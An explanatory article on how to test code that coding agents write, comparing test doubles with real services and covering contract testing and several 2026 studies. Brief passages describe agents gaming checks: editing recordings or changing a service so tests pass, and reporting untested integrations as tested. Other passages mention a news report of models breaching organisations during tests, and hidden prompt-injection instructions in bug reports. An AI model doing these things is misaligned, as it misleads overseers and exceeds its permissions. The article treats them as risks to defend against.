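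A regression test also has to check something that would change if the code broke. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that agents often write thorough-looking tests with weak assertions. In a task from paperless-ngx, a document manager, the researchers replaced the whole function that applies rules to incoming mail with `return 0`. GPT-5.4's test used messages that the program had already processed, so even the correct function had nothing to do. It checked for a result of 0, no calls and two remaining messages, and it still passed with the function replaced. The reference test failed because it used messages that the function had to mark as read, move or delete.

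A test helps most with debugging when it fails because the code is wrong. After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed and allowed them one repair. The share of 20-request sequences that ended with a fully working program rose from 51% to 59%. Agents repaired between a tenth and a third of their missed errors with this message alone, and between a quarter and a half when it also named the failing test. A mocked test can catch mistakes in the shop's own logic, such as a loop that charges a card three times. It can catch a mistake about the payment service only if the double contains correct information about that service.

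## What do runs against real services expose, and what do they cost?

Two projects documented runs against real services in 2026, and the runs exposed a total of eight faults that passing test suites had missed. But tests with real services are slower and less predictable than tests with doubles, and they can charge a card or delete data if they contain a mistake.

### Four features that passed their tests

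*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes an application for grading university exams. A language model proposes a score for each answer, and the teacher accepts or changes it. Weber built the application with a coding assistant that wrote all the code. By July 2026 it had about 9,000 lines of code and 804 automated tests.

Four features passed the full test suite and a smoke test, which is a quick automated check that a program basically works. They then failed in use:

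| Feature | What went wrong | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Document preview | The page showed a security error instead of the document | The browser blocks `data:` addresses, which contain the document itself, inside embedded frames |
| Generating content with the language model | The output was empty, with no error message | A limit on the length of the model's reply cut the reply off |
| Overwriting earlier content | The overwrite destroyed data | The language model had returned an empty response |
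| Sending a plot from a notebook | The request did not work | The plot was too large for the real API |

Running the application in its real environment exposed all four faults. Weber and her colleagues locate them at the browser, the language model's API and the provider's library for sending requests to the model. The tests had replaced the language model with a double, which returns its prepared text regardless of the length limit.

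A mocked test could have caught the destructive overwrite if someone had thought to make the stub return an empty response. The real run was useful because it revealed that the service could return one, and a stub can now reproduce that condition in every later test run.

The project's most serious defect was that edits to one exam appeared in another, because both exams used the same question identifiers. Several hundred passing tests and an automated check of the interface missed it, and a person eventually noticed it on the screen. The defect had nothing to do with doubles, since a test with a real database and a real language model would also have missed it if the test had used only one exam.

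Weber and colleagues suggest that an assistant's tests might be weakest at the boundaries because, when tests take almost no effort to write, developers accumulate them fastest where they are easiest to write. Those are tests of calculations and rules inside the program, while coverage of the browser, frameworks and outside services stays thin. This is their interpretation of their experience, and they did not measure coverage at each boundary.

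### Four gaps in a program that improves an AI system

*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) reports a similar experience with a program that tries to improve an AI system that answers questions about long chat histories. The program sorts the system's wrong answers by cause, has a language model write a repair for the most common cause, and keeps the repair only if it passes several checks. The tests replaced this language model with a double that produced only well-formed repairs.

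Nakajima then added a new kind of repair, which changes the instructions that the answering model receives. The program passed every mocked test, but in real runs the new repairs had no effect. It took several costly runs to find out why, because each run revealed only one gap:

- An outdated setting marked the relevant type of wrong answer as impossible to repair, so the program never tried.
- After the program ran out of attempts on the most common type of wrong answer, it stopped completely instead of moving on to the next type.
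- The program installed the new repairs in a place that the evaluation never read. The repairs changed nothing, so the program discarded them.
- A malformed repair ended the run without a recorded reason.

With the third gap in place, Nakajima would have seen every new repair fail and might have wrongly concluded that this kind of repair does not work. Once the repairs reached the answering model, they raised its accuracy on a separate set of questions by 5 to 10 percentage points in four of five trials.

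Nakajima later wrote a messier test double that also produces broken code, crashes, and repairs that make the results worse. He argues that it would have caught all four gaps at once. This is convincing for the second and fourth gaps, which appear only when repairs fail. It is less convincing for the first and third, which came from a setting and a missing connection elsewhere in the program. A messier double would expose those only if the test also checked that a repair reached the answering model.

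According to the paper, a language model wrote the repairs, but that does not establish who wrote the surrounding program, where the gaps were. The case is therefore evidence about tests with doubles in general and should not count as a failure of agent-written tests.

### What the reports cannot show

Neither report shows how often mocked tests hide faults like these. Weber and colleagues selected incidents that changed their process or escaped their tests, so a feature whose test doubles were accurate would not appear. Dividing the four failures by the project's 62 user stories (small pieces of behaviour, each with acceptance conditions) would not give a failure rate, because a feature may belong to several stories and some faults may remain undiscovered.

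The same person built, used and judged the grading application. She later built a second application with the same assistant, and the researchers did not see the first project's failures again. She had changed the process by then, so their absence does not show that the failures were bad luck. Weber and colleagues also cite a case by Davis and colleagues, in which a single expert inspected almost no generated code and relied on automated checks. There too, users found a defect that the checks had missed.

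To estimate how often mocked tests give different results from real dependencies, researchers would have to run the same code against both for a sample of tests. Case reports are more useful for showing which kinds of fault exist and what kind of run exposes them. For example, a run against a real language model would have exposed the truncated reply, but not the blocked preview, which needed a real browser.

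Programmers have four common ways to bring real software into a test:

| Method | What is real | What usually remains simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Database in a container | The database software | The payment service, and the live shop's data and settings |
| Sandbox account | The provider's API and its client | The bank, the card and the money |
| Temporary environment | All of the project's own components and their configuration | Outside providers, customers' data and heavy traffic |
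| Browser-driven run | The browser and the pages it loads | The customer, and anything simulated behind the pages |

### A real database in a disposable container

A container runs a program in isolation, with its own files and settings, and can be deleted afterwards. Testcontainers is a family of libraries that start containers from inside a test. In Python, a test of the shop's checkout might look like this:

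```python
with PostgresContainer("postgres:17") as database:
    url = database.get_connection_url()
    create_tables(url)
    shop = Shop(database_url=url, payments=approving_stub)
    shop.checkout(customer=7, basket=["shirt"])
    assert stored_orders(url, customer=7) == ["shirt"]
```

The first line starts PostgreSQL 17 in a new container and waits until it accepts connections. The test then gets the database's address, creates the shop's tables with the same script the live shop uses, and passes the address to the shop. After the checkout, `stored_orders` opens a second connection and looks for the order. The library deletes the container when the block ends, so the next run starts with an empty database.

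The second connection lets the test catch a checkout function that never commits the order, because an uncommitted order is visible only on the first connection. The real database also rejects duplicate IDs and follows PostgreSQL's rules for upper and lower case, which a fake built on a dictionary or on SQLite may not do.

Some projects save time by starting one container for all tests and running each test in a transaction that they roll back at the end. If such a test reads the order through the same connection, a missing commit again goes unnoticed.

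A fresh container also lacks the data that the live shop has accumulated. A search that takes a few milliseconds on three orders may take a minute on ten million. The live database may also run a different version or give the shop fewer permissions.

Containers help only with software that the project can run itself, such as PostgreSQL, and a payment company does not give customers a copy of its servers. Some providers publish an emulator, a fake written by the people who know the service best. It is probably more accurate than an agent's fake, though it can still differ from the service.

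### A provider's sandbox account

Many payment companies offer a sandbox account, which accepts the same kinds of request as the live service but moves no money. The programmer registers and receives a test key, a password that the client sends with each request. The test creates the real client with this key and pays with a card number the company reserves for testing. Usually one number triggers an approval and others trigger particular refusals.

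In the earlier payment example, a sandbox would expose both of the agent's mistakes. It would either reject the wrong amount or record a charge that the test can read back and compare with the price. Once the agent corrected the amount, the test would fail again because of the status word. The agent would learn something new about the service from each failure.

The sandbox is still partly fake, because the provider simulates the banks behind it. A test payment may go through immediately, while a real one may wait for the customer to confirm it on a phone. The provider may also set different rate limits for the sandbox or update it before the live service. A passing test shows that the code can communicate with the provider's API, the part that the agent's own test double was most likely to get wrong.

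### A temporary copy of the whole system

A temporary environment is a complete copy of the project's own system, created for one change. A script builds the new version of each component, starts the components on a server, connects them with settings like those of the live system, and loads sample data. It then runs the tests and deletes the environment.

A run against real services can reveal that nobody connected a working component to the rest of the system. For example, a refund handler may pass its own tests even though the shop has no web address for it. The run also tests the configuration, which is outside the code and which unit tests normally don't cover.

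Two of the problems in Weber's first deployment were of this kind. The container software treated the dollar signs in a password hash as variable references, so the server rejected a correct password. The project's list of requirements also omitted a package. The application had worked on Weber's machine, where the package was available, but the export screen failed when someone first opened it on the server.

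Weber and colleagues wrote down the steps after solving these problems. With those instructions, a first deployment took about 30 minutes and a repeat about five. This was one small application, deployed by hand with the assistant's help, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much time an automated environment would take.

A temporary environment normally sends calls for outside providers to sandbox accounts or test doubles. It also has few users, so it may not reveal what happens when two customers try to buy the last shirt at the same moment, unless a test simulates this.

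### A run through the browser

In a browser-driven test, a tool such as Playwright controls a real browser. The test opens the shop's page, adds a shirt to the basket, types a test card number, clicks "Pay" and waits for the confirmation. The request travels from the page through the checkout function to the database, and to the provider's sandbox if the environment uses one.

A test in a real browser can catch a button that sends the wrong data or a page that never finishes loading. It can also catch restrictions that exist only in browsers, such as the one that blocked the preview in the grading application. The smoke test there had passed because it did not reproduce that restriction. A browser test would also have passed if it had checked only that the page contained a frame for the preview, because the frame was present. It would have needed to look for the document's text inside the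 frame.

A failed browser test gives little help in finding the cause. "The confirmation did not appear" could mean a fault in the page, the checkout function, the database or the network, so an agent has to search the logs of several components. A failed test against a database in a container points to the database connection or the code around it.

### Generating tests that use real objects

Avoiding doubles is easier for code in the same project, but the test then has to create the real objects correctly. *LLM-based Mockless Unit Test Generation for Java* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MocklessTester, a tool for generating such tests. Another version of the paper, *LLM-based Low-Level Integration Test Generation for Java*, calls the tool IntTestGen and its output integration tests.

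One example is a Java class that writes XML. The class needs three other objects to work, and a test has to call `setNextName` before `writeStartObject`. A language model given only this class's code invented a method for creating the object and left out the call to `setNextName`. A mock would have avoided both problems, but the test would not have run the real objects together.

MocklessTester gives the language model more information and checks its answers:

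1. The tool searches the project for code that creates and uses each dependency, and puts short examples in the prompt.
2. It lists the available classes, methods and constructors, so that it can detect invented names.
3. It infers from the code which method calls have to come before others.
4. It chooses parts of the class that the tests do not yet cover, and the model writes tests for them with real objects.
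5. It compiles and runs each test. The model has up to five attempts to repair a failing one, and if a repair breaks a rule about names or order, the model has to explain how its next version follows the rule.

Xu and colleagues compared MocklessTester with PANTA, an earlier tool that also uses a language model. They ran both tools with the small model Qwen3-Coder-30B on 130 classes from 14 established projects and 30 classes from five projects that began after the model's training data ended. In the table, a branch is one of the possible paths at a decision, such as an `if` statement.

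| Average result | Established projects: PANTA | Established projects: MocklessTester | New projects: PANTA | New projects: MocklessTester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines covered | 68.8% | 88.8% | 53.3% | 76.0% |
| Branches covered | 58.8% | 83.7% | 42.3% | 58.1% |
| Deliberate faults caught | 38.3% | 52.0% | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Lines covered in dependencies, per project | 819 | 1,197 | 224 | 279 |

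Coverage rose considerably, but in the five new projects the tests caught almost the same share of deliberate faults. PANTA did better in two of them. Xu and colleagues note that it wrote more tests there and so had more chances to catch a fault, and that precise assertions are hard to write for complex behaviour. Running more real code gives a test more to check, but the model still has to work out the correct result.

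The gain in dependency coverage is uneven. One project, Apache Commons Compress, accounts for 44% of the total increase in the established projects, and PANTA covered more dependency lines in three of the 14. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of using real objects instead of mocks, because PANTA's tests ran hundreds of dependency lines per project too, and the tools differ in how they plan and repair tests.

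The tool is also limited because it adds only passing tests to the final test suite. If a test with real objects fails because two classes do not work together, the tool may handle the failure as an error in the test and change the test until it passes. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that the tool could mistake a defect in the code for an incorrect order of calls and avoid that order from then on. For the established projects, they used versions without the known bugs, so the results are more informative about catching later mistakes than about finding existing ones.

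MocklessTester averaged 109 seconds and 26,600 tokens per method in the established projects, and 70 seconds and 25,500 tokens in the new ones. Its total was higher than PANTA's, partly because it spent more rounds improving its tests. For most teams, this would be a modest amount of time and tokens if they generate the tests once.

MocklessTester did worst on a project that turns commands for the web tool cURL into requests. It covered 60% of the lines and 30% of the branches. Valid tests needed valid cURL commands, but the project's code does not contain the rules for writing them, and the parser's error messages gave little help. An agent faces the same difficulty with a payment service whose rules exist only on the company's servers. All the dependency lines in the study were in the project itself, so the results do not show how well the method would work with outside services.

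### Time and unstable results

Ning and colleagues cite a study by Spadini and colleagues, in which 83% of test cases with mocks used them to replace dependencies that were hard to set up, unreliable or unavailable. Real services are therefore likely to be hard to set up or run reliably in many of the places where agents now use test doubles.

Delays add up quickly when an agent reruns the tests after each edit. If a project has 100 tests that each take two seconds with a sandbox account, an agent that runs them 20 times during a task waits 67 minutes. With doubles that take a hundredth of a second each, the same 20 runs take 20 seconds. Running the tests in parallel helps until they reach the provider's rate limit. Most projects would do better to use doubles after each edit and the real services once, before merging the change.

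Real services also make tests fail for reasons unrelated to the code. If each of 50 tests has a 1% chance of such a failure, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one test fails is:

`1 − 0.99^50 = 39.5%`

An agent that treats such a failure as a bug in the code may change correct code. Rerunning each failed test once reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 0.5%, but it also hides real intermittent faults, such as a second charge after a slow reply. Rerunning does not help when the whole sandbox is down, because every test then fails twice.

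Language models are especially awkward dependencies in this respect. Nakajima set the answering model's randomness to zero and still estimated that its accuracy varied by about 2 to 4 percentage points between runs. Results can change if the provider groups requests differently, uses other hardware or updates the model without notice. One of his five trials showed a 5-point improvement, not much larger than this variation. A saved response removes the variation from the test, but the live program still has to handle it.

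### Keys, charges and actions that nobody can undo

A test against a live or sandbox account needs a key, and an agent that can read the key can also print it in a log or save it in a file that later becomes public. A test key limits the damage because it cannot move money. The worst mistake is to give the agent a live key, since the tests look the same with either key. The shop can add a line that stops the tests if the key belongs to the live account.

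Sandbox payments are usually free, but each call to a language model or a text-message service may cost money. An agent stuck in a loop can run up a bill without making progress. A spending limit on the account is safer than telling the agent to be careful, because the agent can overlook an instruction.

Connecting a real service is occasionally less work than faking it. In the grading application, the developer needed believable scores for each answer to try out the review screen, and Weber and colleagues judged that inventing them would have taken more work than connecting the real language model. Test doubles save the most effort when the test needs only a simple response.

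Tests against real services can do things that cannot be undone. A test can send an order confirmation to a real customer, and one that clears "old" records may delete the wrong ones if it runs against the live database. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The shop's risks are smaller, but they also depend on whether the programmers are right about which outside systems a test can reach.

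### Errors that a real service does not produce on request

A payment sandbox may provide a test card number that triggers a declined payment, but it rarely provides a way to make the server stop responding. A stub can simulate an unresponsive server only if the programmer knows which error the real client raises when that happens.

The programmer can often test how the bank's client software handles a missing reply without using the real bank. The test connects the real client to a small local program that accepts the connection and never replies, then checks whether the client raises a timeout error, returns an empty reply or waits forever. A fake server is enough here because the client determines what the checkout function receives. A similar program placed between the shop and a database container can delay or cut the connection during a write.

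After a lost reply, the shop can't tell whether the bank authorised the payment or never received the request, so it has to handle both cases. How it should do so depends on the bank's rules for repeated requests, which the programmer has to get from the bank's documentation or from the bank itself.

### Why agents often work offline

Many agents run in a workspace with no network access, or with access to only a few approved addresses, partly because they might take irreversible actions. Agents also read text from outside the project, such as bug reports, which may contain hidden instructions to send the project's code or keys to another server. An agent without a network connection can't carry them out. Researchers who test agents also keep tasks offline to make results more repeatable and to prevent the agent from looking up a published solution.

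The restriction rules out sandbox accounts and often database containers too. The computer has to download the database's container image before the first run, and the agent needs permission to start containers, which on many systems gives it almost complete control of the machine. Teams can download the image in advance. To avoid giving the agent that permission, they can start the database themselves and give the agent only its address.

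When a test calls an outside service, a team can have the agent write the test and a separate system run it. That system holds the test key, runs the test after the agent finishes an edit, and returns the result. The agent never sees the key, but it waits longer for feedback and may have to guess why the test failed if the returned message is short. Until that system has run the test, the agent has no evidence that it passes, even if its report describes the integration as tested.

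### When an end-to-end run uses a fake

Even a run through the whole system can avoid the real service without anyone noticing. Programs often contain a fake for testing. The grading application, for instance, can use a model from Anthropic, a model from OpenAI or a fake, depending on its settings. This is a sensible design as long as someone chooses the fake deliberately. The risk comes from code that chooses it automatically:

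```python
def payment_client():
    key = os.environ.get("PAYMENT_KEY")
    if not key:
        return FakePayments()
    return PaymentClient(key)
```

An agent might write this so that the shop starts in a workspace without a key. Suppose the temporary environment stores the key under a slightly different name, `PAYMENTS_KEY`. The function finds no key and returns the fake. The browser test buys a shirt, the fake approves the payment, the shop saves the order as paid, and the page shows a confirmation. The test passes although the payment company has received no request. If the live shop's key has the same wrong name, the shop will send out shirts without charging for them.

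The confirmation page and the shop's own log cannot reveal this, because the shop would produce both in the same way with the fake. Better evidence comes from the payment company. The test can attach a new reference to each purchase and then look for it in the company's records:

```python
reference = f"test-{uuid4()}"
buy_in_browser("shirt", reference)
charges = sandbox_records.find(reference)
assert [charge.amount for charge in charges] == [2500]
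```

`uuid4` creates a practically unique code, so a charge from an earlier run cannot satisfy the test. The last line requires exactly one charge of 2500 cents, so it fails if the company received no request, the wrong amount or two charges. The code behind `sandbox_records` has to contact the company directly, because if it used the shop's `payment_client` function, it might query the same fake. A person can also look up the reference on the company's website, which is worth doing at least once when an agent wrote both the shop and the test.

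For a database, the equivalent evidence is a stored row that the test reads through a separate connection. For a service that stores nothing, such as one that calculates delivery prices, the evidence may be an entry in the provider's request log. A log entry is weaker evidence than a stored charge because it may show only that a request arrived, not whether the service accepted it.

The test also needs to check the page, because the company's records can contain a correct charge even if the shop misreads the reply.

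The third gap in Nakajima's program was that the repairs never reached the language model. The runs used a real model and produced real scores, and the scores alone suggested that the repairs were useless. The text that the model received would also have exposed this gap, because the repairs were missing from it.

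## How can a double be kept true to the service it replaces?

A double stays accurate only if someone keeps comparing its responses with the real service's and corrects it when they differ. The comparison can run separately from the tests that use the double, so those tests stay fast.

### How a consumer-driven contract test works

Pact is an open-source tool that makes this comparison for two programs that exchange requests and responses. Pact's documentation calls the program that sends the requests the consumer and the program that answers them the provider. In the shop, the checkout code is the consumer and the payment service is the provider. The method is "consumer-driven" because the consumer's tests produce the contract. It works like this:

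1. The consumer's programmer describes an interaction, which consists of a request and a minimal response. The response lists only the parts that the consumer uses.
2. The consumer's test runs the real consumer code, which sends its request to a mock provider that Pact has started. If the request matches the description, the mock provider returns the prepared response.
3. The test checks that the consumer code understood the response. Pact then writes all the interactions to a file, the contract.
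4. The consumer's build publishes the file to a Pact Broker, a server that stores contracts and test results. As Pact's documentation on the broker explains, a changed contract can automatically start the provider's build.
5. In the provider's build, Pact sends each request to the real provider code. Verification passes if each response contains at least the data in the contract, so extra fields do no harm.
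6. Before a release, the deployment script asks the broker whether this version has passed against the versions now in production.

Some requests work only if certain data exists. For example, charge 81 must exist before it can be refunded. Pact calls this condition a provider state. The contract names the state, and the provider's programmers write code that puts the charge in the database before Pact sends the request.

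Pact's *Can I Deploy* gives an example of the check before release. Version 56 of the provider is in production. Version 23 of the consumer has passed against it, so the broker allows version 23 to be released. Version 24 has passed only against version 58 of the provider, so the command returns an error code. According to Pact's *Provider verification results*, this stops the release if the deployment script is set to stop on errors.

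The check also protects the consumer from changes by the provider. *Pact Testing*, a guide for developers of the British government's website, describes a provider that removes a field from its response without knowing that a consumer reads it. If the contract includes the field, the provider's build fails before the change reaches anyone.

### The payment call as a contract

Suppose the payment service belongs to another team in the shop's own company. A coding agent again writes a `pay` function that sends 25.00 and expects "ok", although the service requires 2500 cents and answers "succeeded". The agent also writes a Pact test from the same assumptions. In simplified form, the contract contains this interaction:

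```json
{
  "request": {
    "method": "POST", "path": "/charges",
    "body": {"amount": 25.00, "currency": "eur"}
  },
  "response": {"status": 200, "body": {"status": "ok"}}
}
```

The mock provider receives 25.00, as the interaction requires, and returns "ok". The `pay` function returns true, the test passes, and Pact writes both of the agent's mistakes into the contract. Only the provider's verification can reveal them:

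| Contract | Code | Consumer's test | Provider's verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25.00 and "ok" | Sends 25.00, expects "ok" | Passes | Fails: the service refuses 25.00 |
| 2500 and "ok" | Sends 2500, expects "ok" | Passes | Fails: the service answers "succeeded" |
| 2500 and "succeeded" | Sends 2500, expects "ok" | Fails: `pay` returns false | Does not run, because there is no new contract |
| 2500 and "succeeded" | Sends 2500, expects "succeeded" | Passes | Passes |

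A contract that an agent wrote and no provider has verified is just another double. Pact's *FAQ* compares writing the contract file by hand, or generating it from a description of the API, to "marking your own exam".

A failed verification shows that the two programs disagree, but not which one is wrong. The FAQ calls it "a little unfortunate" that the provider's build fails even when the mistake is the consumer's. An agent that can edit both programs might make the build pass by changing the service to answer "ok", which would break every other consumer. Pact's page on pending contracts describes a setting for new expectations that the provider does not yet meet. With this setting, the provider's build continues but the broker still records the failure, so the provider can release and the consumer should not.

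### What verification can miss

An agent can write a Pact test that never runs the code it is meant to test. Pact's Python documentation lists sending the test's requests with a general-purpose HTTP library as a common mistake. If the agent's test sends 2500 that way, the contract is correct and the provider verifies it, even though `pay` still sends 25.00.

Pact also lets a contract require only the type of a value. This suits an order number, which differs on every run, but not a value that the code compares with a specific word, such as the payment status. If the agent marks the status as "any text" and gives "ok" as the example, the mock provider returns "ok" and the consumer's test passes. The real service returns "succeeded", which is also text, so verification passes too. In the live shop, `pay` would still report every successful payment as failed, because it checks for "ok".

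Verification compares responses but doesn't check what the request did. Suppose a shop sends 25.00 for a €25 shirt, and the payment service drops the decimals, charges 25 cents and answers "succeeded". Once the agent has corrected the status word, the contract passes on both sides, but the shop sells the shirt for 25 cents. Adding the amount to the expected response may not help, because a reply of 25 looks right to anyone who thinks the unit is euros. The FAQ leaves such behaviour to the provider's own tests, but those don't cover the price of the shirt, so someone has to check an actual charge at least once.

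A contract is a set of examples, so it covers only the cases someone wrote down. This is why Pact does not support optional fields, according to its FAQ. If a contract allowed a list to be empty and the provider's test data contained only empty lists, verification would pass without checking any list items. A refused card and an unknown currency each need a separate interaction, and each interaction takes time to run and maintain.

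The provider's side can also contain doubles. If the payment team replaces the bank with a stub during verification, the contract still checks the format of the payment service's answers, but any refusal in those answers comes from the stub rather than the bank.

### When the provider is an outside company

Pact's usage guidelines exclude public APIs and services whose owners will not use Pact. A payment company with thousands of customers is unlikely to run one shop's contract in its build, so the shop itself has to compare its double with the real service.

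*Contract Test* (2011), a short article on Martin Fowler's website, recommends keeping the double for ordinary tests and periodically sending the same calls to the real service, preferably to a test instance. The payment company's sandbox account can serve as that instance. The script needs only a few lines:

```python
for case in load_contract("payments.json"):
    reply = sandbox.send(case.request)
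    assert contains(reply, case.expected), case.name
```

If the double reads its answers from the same file as the daily check, the shop's tests and the check will always use the same answers. A contract with 20 interactions needs only 20 requests per check, no matter how many tests use the double or how often an agent reruns them.

The article suggests that checking once a day is often enough, because the timing should depend on how often the service changes, not how often the shop's code does. A daily check suits drift in the service, but an agent's misunderstanding is there from the start, so the team should also run any new or changed interaction against the sandbox before merging it.

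According to the article, a failed daily check does not have to block an unrelated release, but it should create a task. The team may need to update the double and the code, and often to talk to the provider. Speedscale, a company that sells software for replaying network traffic, gives an example of a failure without such a check. A parcel carrier renames the field `status` to `shipmentStatus`. The program that warns customers about late parcels no longer finds a status, so it treats no parcel as late and stops sending warnings. There are no errors in production, and every test passes because the stubs still use the old name. A daily request to the carrier would show that `status` is missing.

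### Checking against a published schema

Many companies also publish a schema file, often in the OpenAPI format, that lists their API's addresses and the fields and types of each request and response. An agent in an offline workspace can use a validator to check a double's requests and responses against the schema, without an API key.

How much this catches in the payment example depends on how detailed the schema is:

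| What the schema contains | Effect on the agent's contract |
|---|---|
| `amount` is an integer | A validator that follows the current standard accepts 25.00 but rejects 24.99 |
| `status` is text | The validator accepts "ok" |
| `status` is either "succeeded" or "refused" | The validator rejects "ok" |
| A comment that the amount is in cents | The validator ignores it |

The surprising result in the first row arises because the newest versions of OpenAPI use the JSON Schema standard, which counts any number with a zero decimal part, such as 25.00, as an integer. A test with a price of 24.99 would have exposed the mistake.

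A schema usually explains what a field means, such as the unit of an amount, only in comments. An agent should read those comments, but no validator will catch a misreading. A schema also leaves out most rules about order and state. It can require a refund request to contain a charge number and an amount, but it normally has no rule that the charge must already exist, that the refund cannot exceed it, or that a second refund of the same charge will fail.

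The same gap affects doubles that a tool generates from a schema. *MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026), a study of stand-ins for remote services, points out that a payment service double generated this way approves every correctly formatted request, whatever the card or amount. It is still safer than a double with invented field names.

*Invariant-Driven Automated Testing* (2026), a thesis, presents a language for writing the missing rules into an API's specification as properties, and a tool that generates tests from them. The tool found every error in a deliberately faulty application, as long as it made its calls in a suitable order. But for the shop to use this approach, the payment company would have to write the properties, or the shop would have to guess them.

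PactFlow, a commercial service built around Pact, can compare the consumer's recorded expectations with the provider's OpenAPI file. Neither program has to run, and PactFlow lists testing against outside companies' services among the uses. The comparison would detect "ok" if the schema lists the permitted words. But because it only compares two documents, it misses any difference between the schema and the running service. If the company offers a sandbox, sending the requests there gives better evidence.

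### Recorded replies

A team can record a stub's answers from the real service instead of writing them by hand. Tools such as VCR and WireMock can pass a program's requests on to the service, save each request with its response, and later answer the same requests from the saved file. If the service is a payment API, a status such as "succeeded" in the stub then comes from the payment company rather than from the coding agent.

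A recording of the service's responses is accurate on the day someone makes it. Speedscale recommends saving the date with it, since recorded responses were "at least true once". The file does not change when the service does, so the team has to record again from time to time and compare the versions. Order numbers and dates will differ, but a renamed field should stand out. The recorder also has to remove secret keys and customers' details before it saves anything.

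A test that replays a recording will catch a wrong amount only if the tool compares the whole request. By default, VCR.py, the Python version of VCR, compares the method and the address but not the body, so the team has to turn that comparison on. An agent can also edit a recording by hand to make a test pass, and the edited recording looks like any other. Having a separate job make the recordings and save them in a folder the agent cannot change would prevent this.

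A recording has no response to a request that nobody recorded. Zhang measured how much this matters with 110 test scenarios for 14 pairs of programs in which one program calls the other. Each scenario ran against the real service and several stand-ins. The table shows the average share of scenarios in which a stand-in's responses had the right structure, and the average share in which they also had the right values.

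| Stand-in | Right structure | Right structure and values |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded traffic | 11% | 0% |
| Closest recorded response, adapted to the new request | 37% | 7% |
| Language model with the caller's code and a summary of traffic | 33% | 18% |
| Language model that also has the service's own code | 99% | 93% |

In one scenario, a payment service declined any charge above 100 dollars. The recordings contained only approvals, so the replay approved a charge of 100.01 dollars.

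The zero makes recordings look worse than they are. In two of the three systems, the recorded traffic left out the response content, so the replay had no correct values to return. Zhang also wrote the scenarios to emphasise errors and unusual cases that were missing from the recordings. The result shows that recordings of ordinary use don't cover refusals and limits, but does not measure how well a complete recording answers the requests it contains.

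The third row is more informative about coding agents, because a language model that sees only the caller's code and a traffic summary is in much the same position as an agent writing a double for an outside company's service. The model produced the right values in 18% of scenarios. Zhang gave its 90 failures to two stronger models, which together fixed only 11. Zhang then gave the original model one example response for each address, with the changing values removed. With these examples, the model got the structure right in 56 of the 79 scenarios that the stronger models had not fixed, and the share of all scenarios with the right values rose from 18% to 40%.

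The model in this study answered each request as the tests ran, taking 1.5 to 3 seconds, rather than writing stubs in advance. Even so, the results suggest that giving an agent a saved reply is a cheaper way to improve its doubles than switching to a stronger model.

### One set of tests for the fake and the real component

A fake such as an in-memory database has behaviour of its own, which a list of recorded replies cannot check well. *How I write contract tests* (2015) describes a solution: write one set of tests for the fake's interface and run it against both the fake and the real implementation. PythonSpeed's *Fast tests for slow services* calls the result a verified fake. In Python, it might look like this:

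```python
@pytest.fixture(params=["fake", "real"])
def orders(request):
    if request.param == "fake":
        return FakeOrders()
    return PostgresOrders(test_database_url)

def test_duplicate_id(orders):
    orders.save(id=7, item="shirt")
    with pytest.raises(DuplicateOrder):
        orders.save(id=7, item="shoes")
```

The testing tool pytest runs `test_duplicate_id` twice, once with PostgreSQL and once with a fake built on a Python dictionary. The test would pass with PostgreSQL and fail with the fake, because the dictionary overwrites the shirt already stored under that ID. After adding the missing check for duplicate IDs to the fake, the programmer can use it with more confidence in the rest of the shop's tests.

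The combination of results shows where the mistake is likely to be:

| Fake | Real component | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The fake lacks a behaviour or gets it wrong |
| Passes | Fails | The author misunderstood the component and built the mistake into the fake |
| Fails | Fails | The test's expectation is wrong |
| Passes | Passes | The two agree in this case |

The second row is the one to look for when an agent has written both the fake and the tests. It appears only if the tests run against the real component. If the agent's workspace has no database, the agent may mark the "real" version as skipped, and the report will show passing tests and a few skipped ones. A build system with a database can treat a skipped test as a failure.

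The shared tests should cover the behaviour that the rest of the shop relies on, including errors. They can only reveal differences in behaviour that they exercise. If they all use one connection, for example, they will not catch code that fails to commit an order. The tests also have to delete the data they create, because the real database keeps order 7 for the next run while a new fake starts empty.

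### Using existing stubs to test the real component

Every stub encodes an assumption that a method of its dependency returns a particular value for particular arguments. When the dependency belongs to the same project, a tool can collect these assumptions and use them in tests of the real class. *Improving LLM-Driven Test Generation by Learning from Mocking Information* (Lee, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents MockMill, a tool that does this for Java.

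MockMill finds the classes that a project's tests replace with doubles, excluding those from outside libraries. For each class, it extracts the stubs and mock assertions, with their methods, arguments and return values. It gives these details and the class's source code to a language model, which writes tests that create and use real objects of that class. MockMill compiles and runs the tests and returns any errors to the model until the tests pass or the attempts run out.

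Lee and colleagues tried MockMill on ten classes from six open-source projects, with four models and ten runs each. The aim was to cover more code and catch more deliberately inserted faults. With the three stronger models, about 99% of the tests eventually passed, and they covered a median of 91% to 94% of the lines and caught a median of 62% to 89% of the faults. With the weakest model, GPT-4o mini, the medians were 58% of the lines and 43% of the faults.

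A model can write good tests from the source code alone, so these figures do not show what the stubs contributed. The researchers therefore gave GPT-5 mini the same prompt with and without the information from the stubs. They then counted the faults that only one of four sets of tests caught: the two from GPT-5 mini, the developers' own, and those from an older tool that generates tests at random. In four of the ten classes, the tests with stub information caught more such faults than the tests without it. The largest difference was in a class that manages customers, where the tests with stub information alone caught 24.6% of the faults, compared with 1.8% for the tests without it. The two counts were equal in the other six classes, and zero in five of those. At most 2.6% of lines were reached only by the tests with stub information.

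Overall, the differences in coverage and in the share of faults caught were not statistically significant. The stubs may help in some classes, but ten classes are too few to show how often. Lee and colleagues put the extra cost at 5% to 15%, but their table of costs gives 3% to 31%, depending on the model.

None of this measures whether MockMill can find stubs that are wrong, which would be its most interesting use here. Suppose a checkout test contains a stub that returns 5 as the delivery price to Germany, while the shop's real delivery class returns 500, in cents. A test of the real class that expects 5 will fail and expose the false stub. But MockMill treats a failing test as wrong and has the model repair it. The model changes 5 to 500, the new test passes, and the stub in the checkout test still returns 5. The model might also write 500 from the start, since it can read the delivery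 class, and then the test would not expose the stub.

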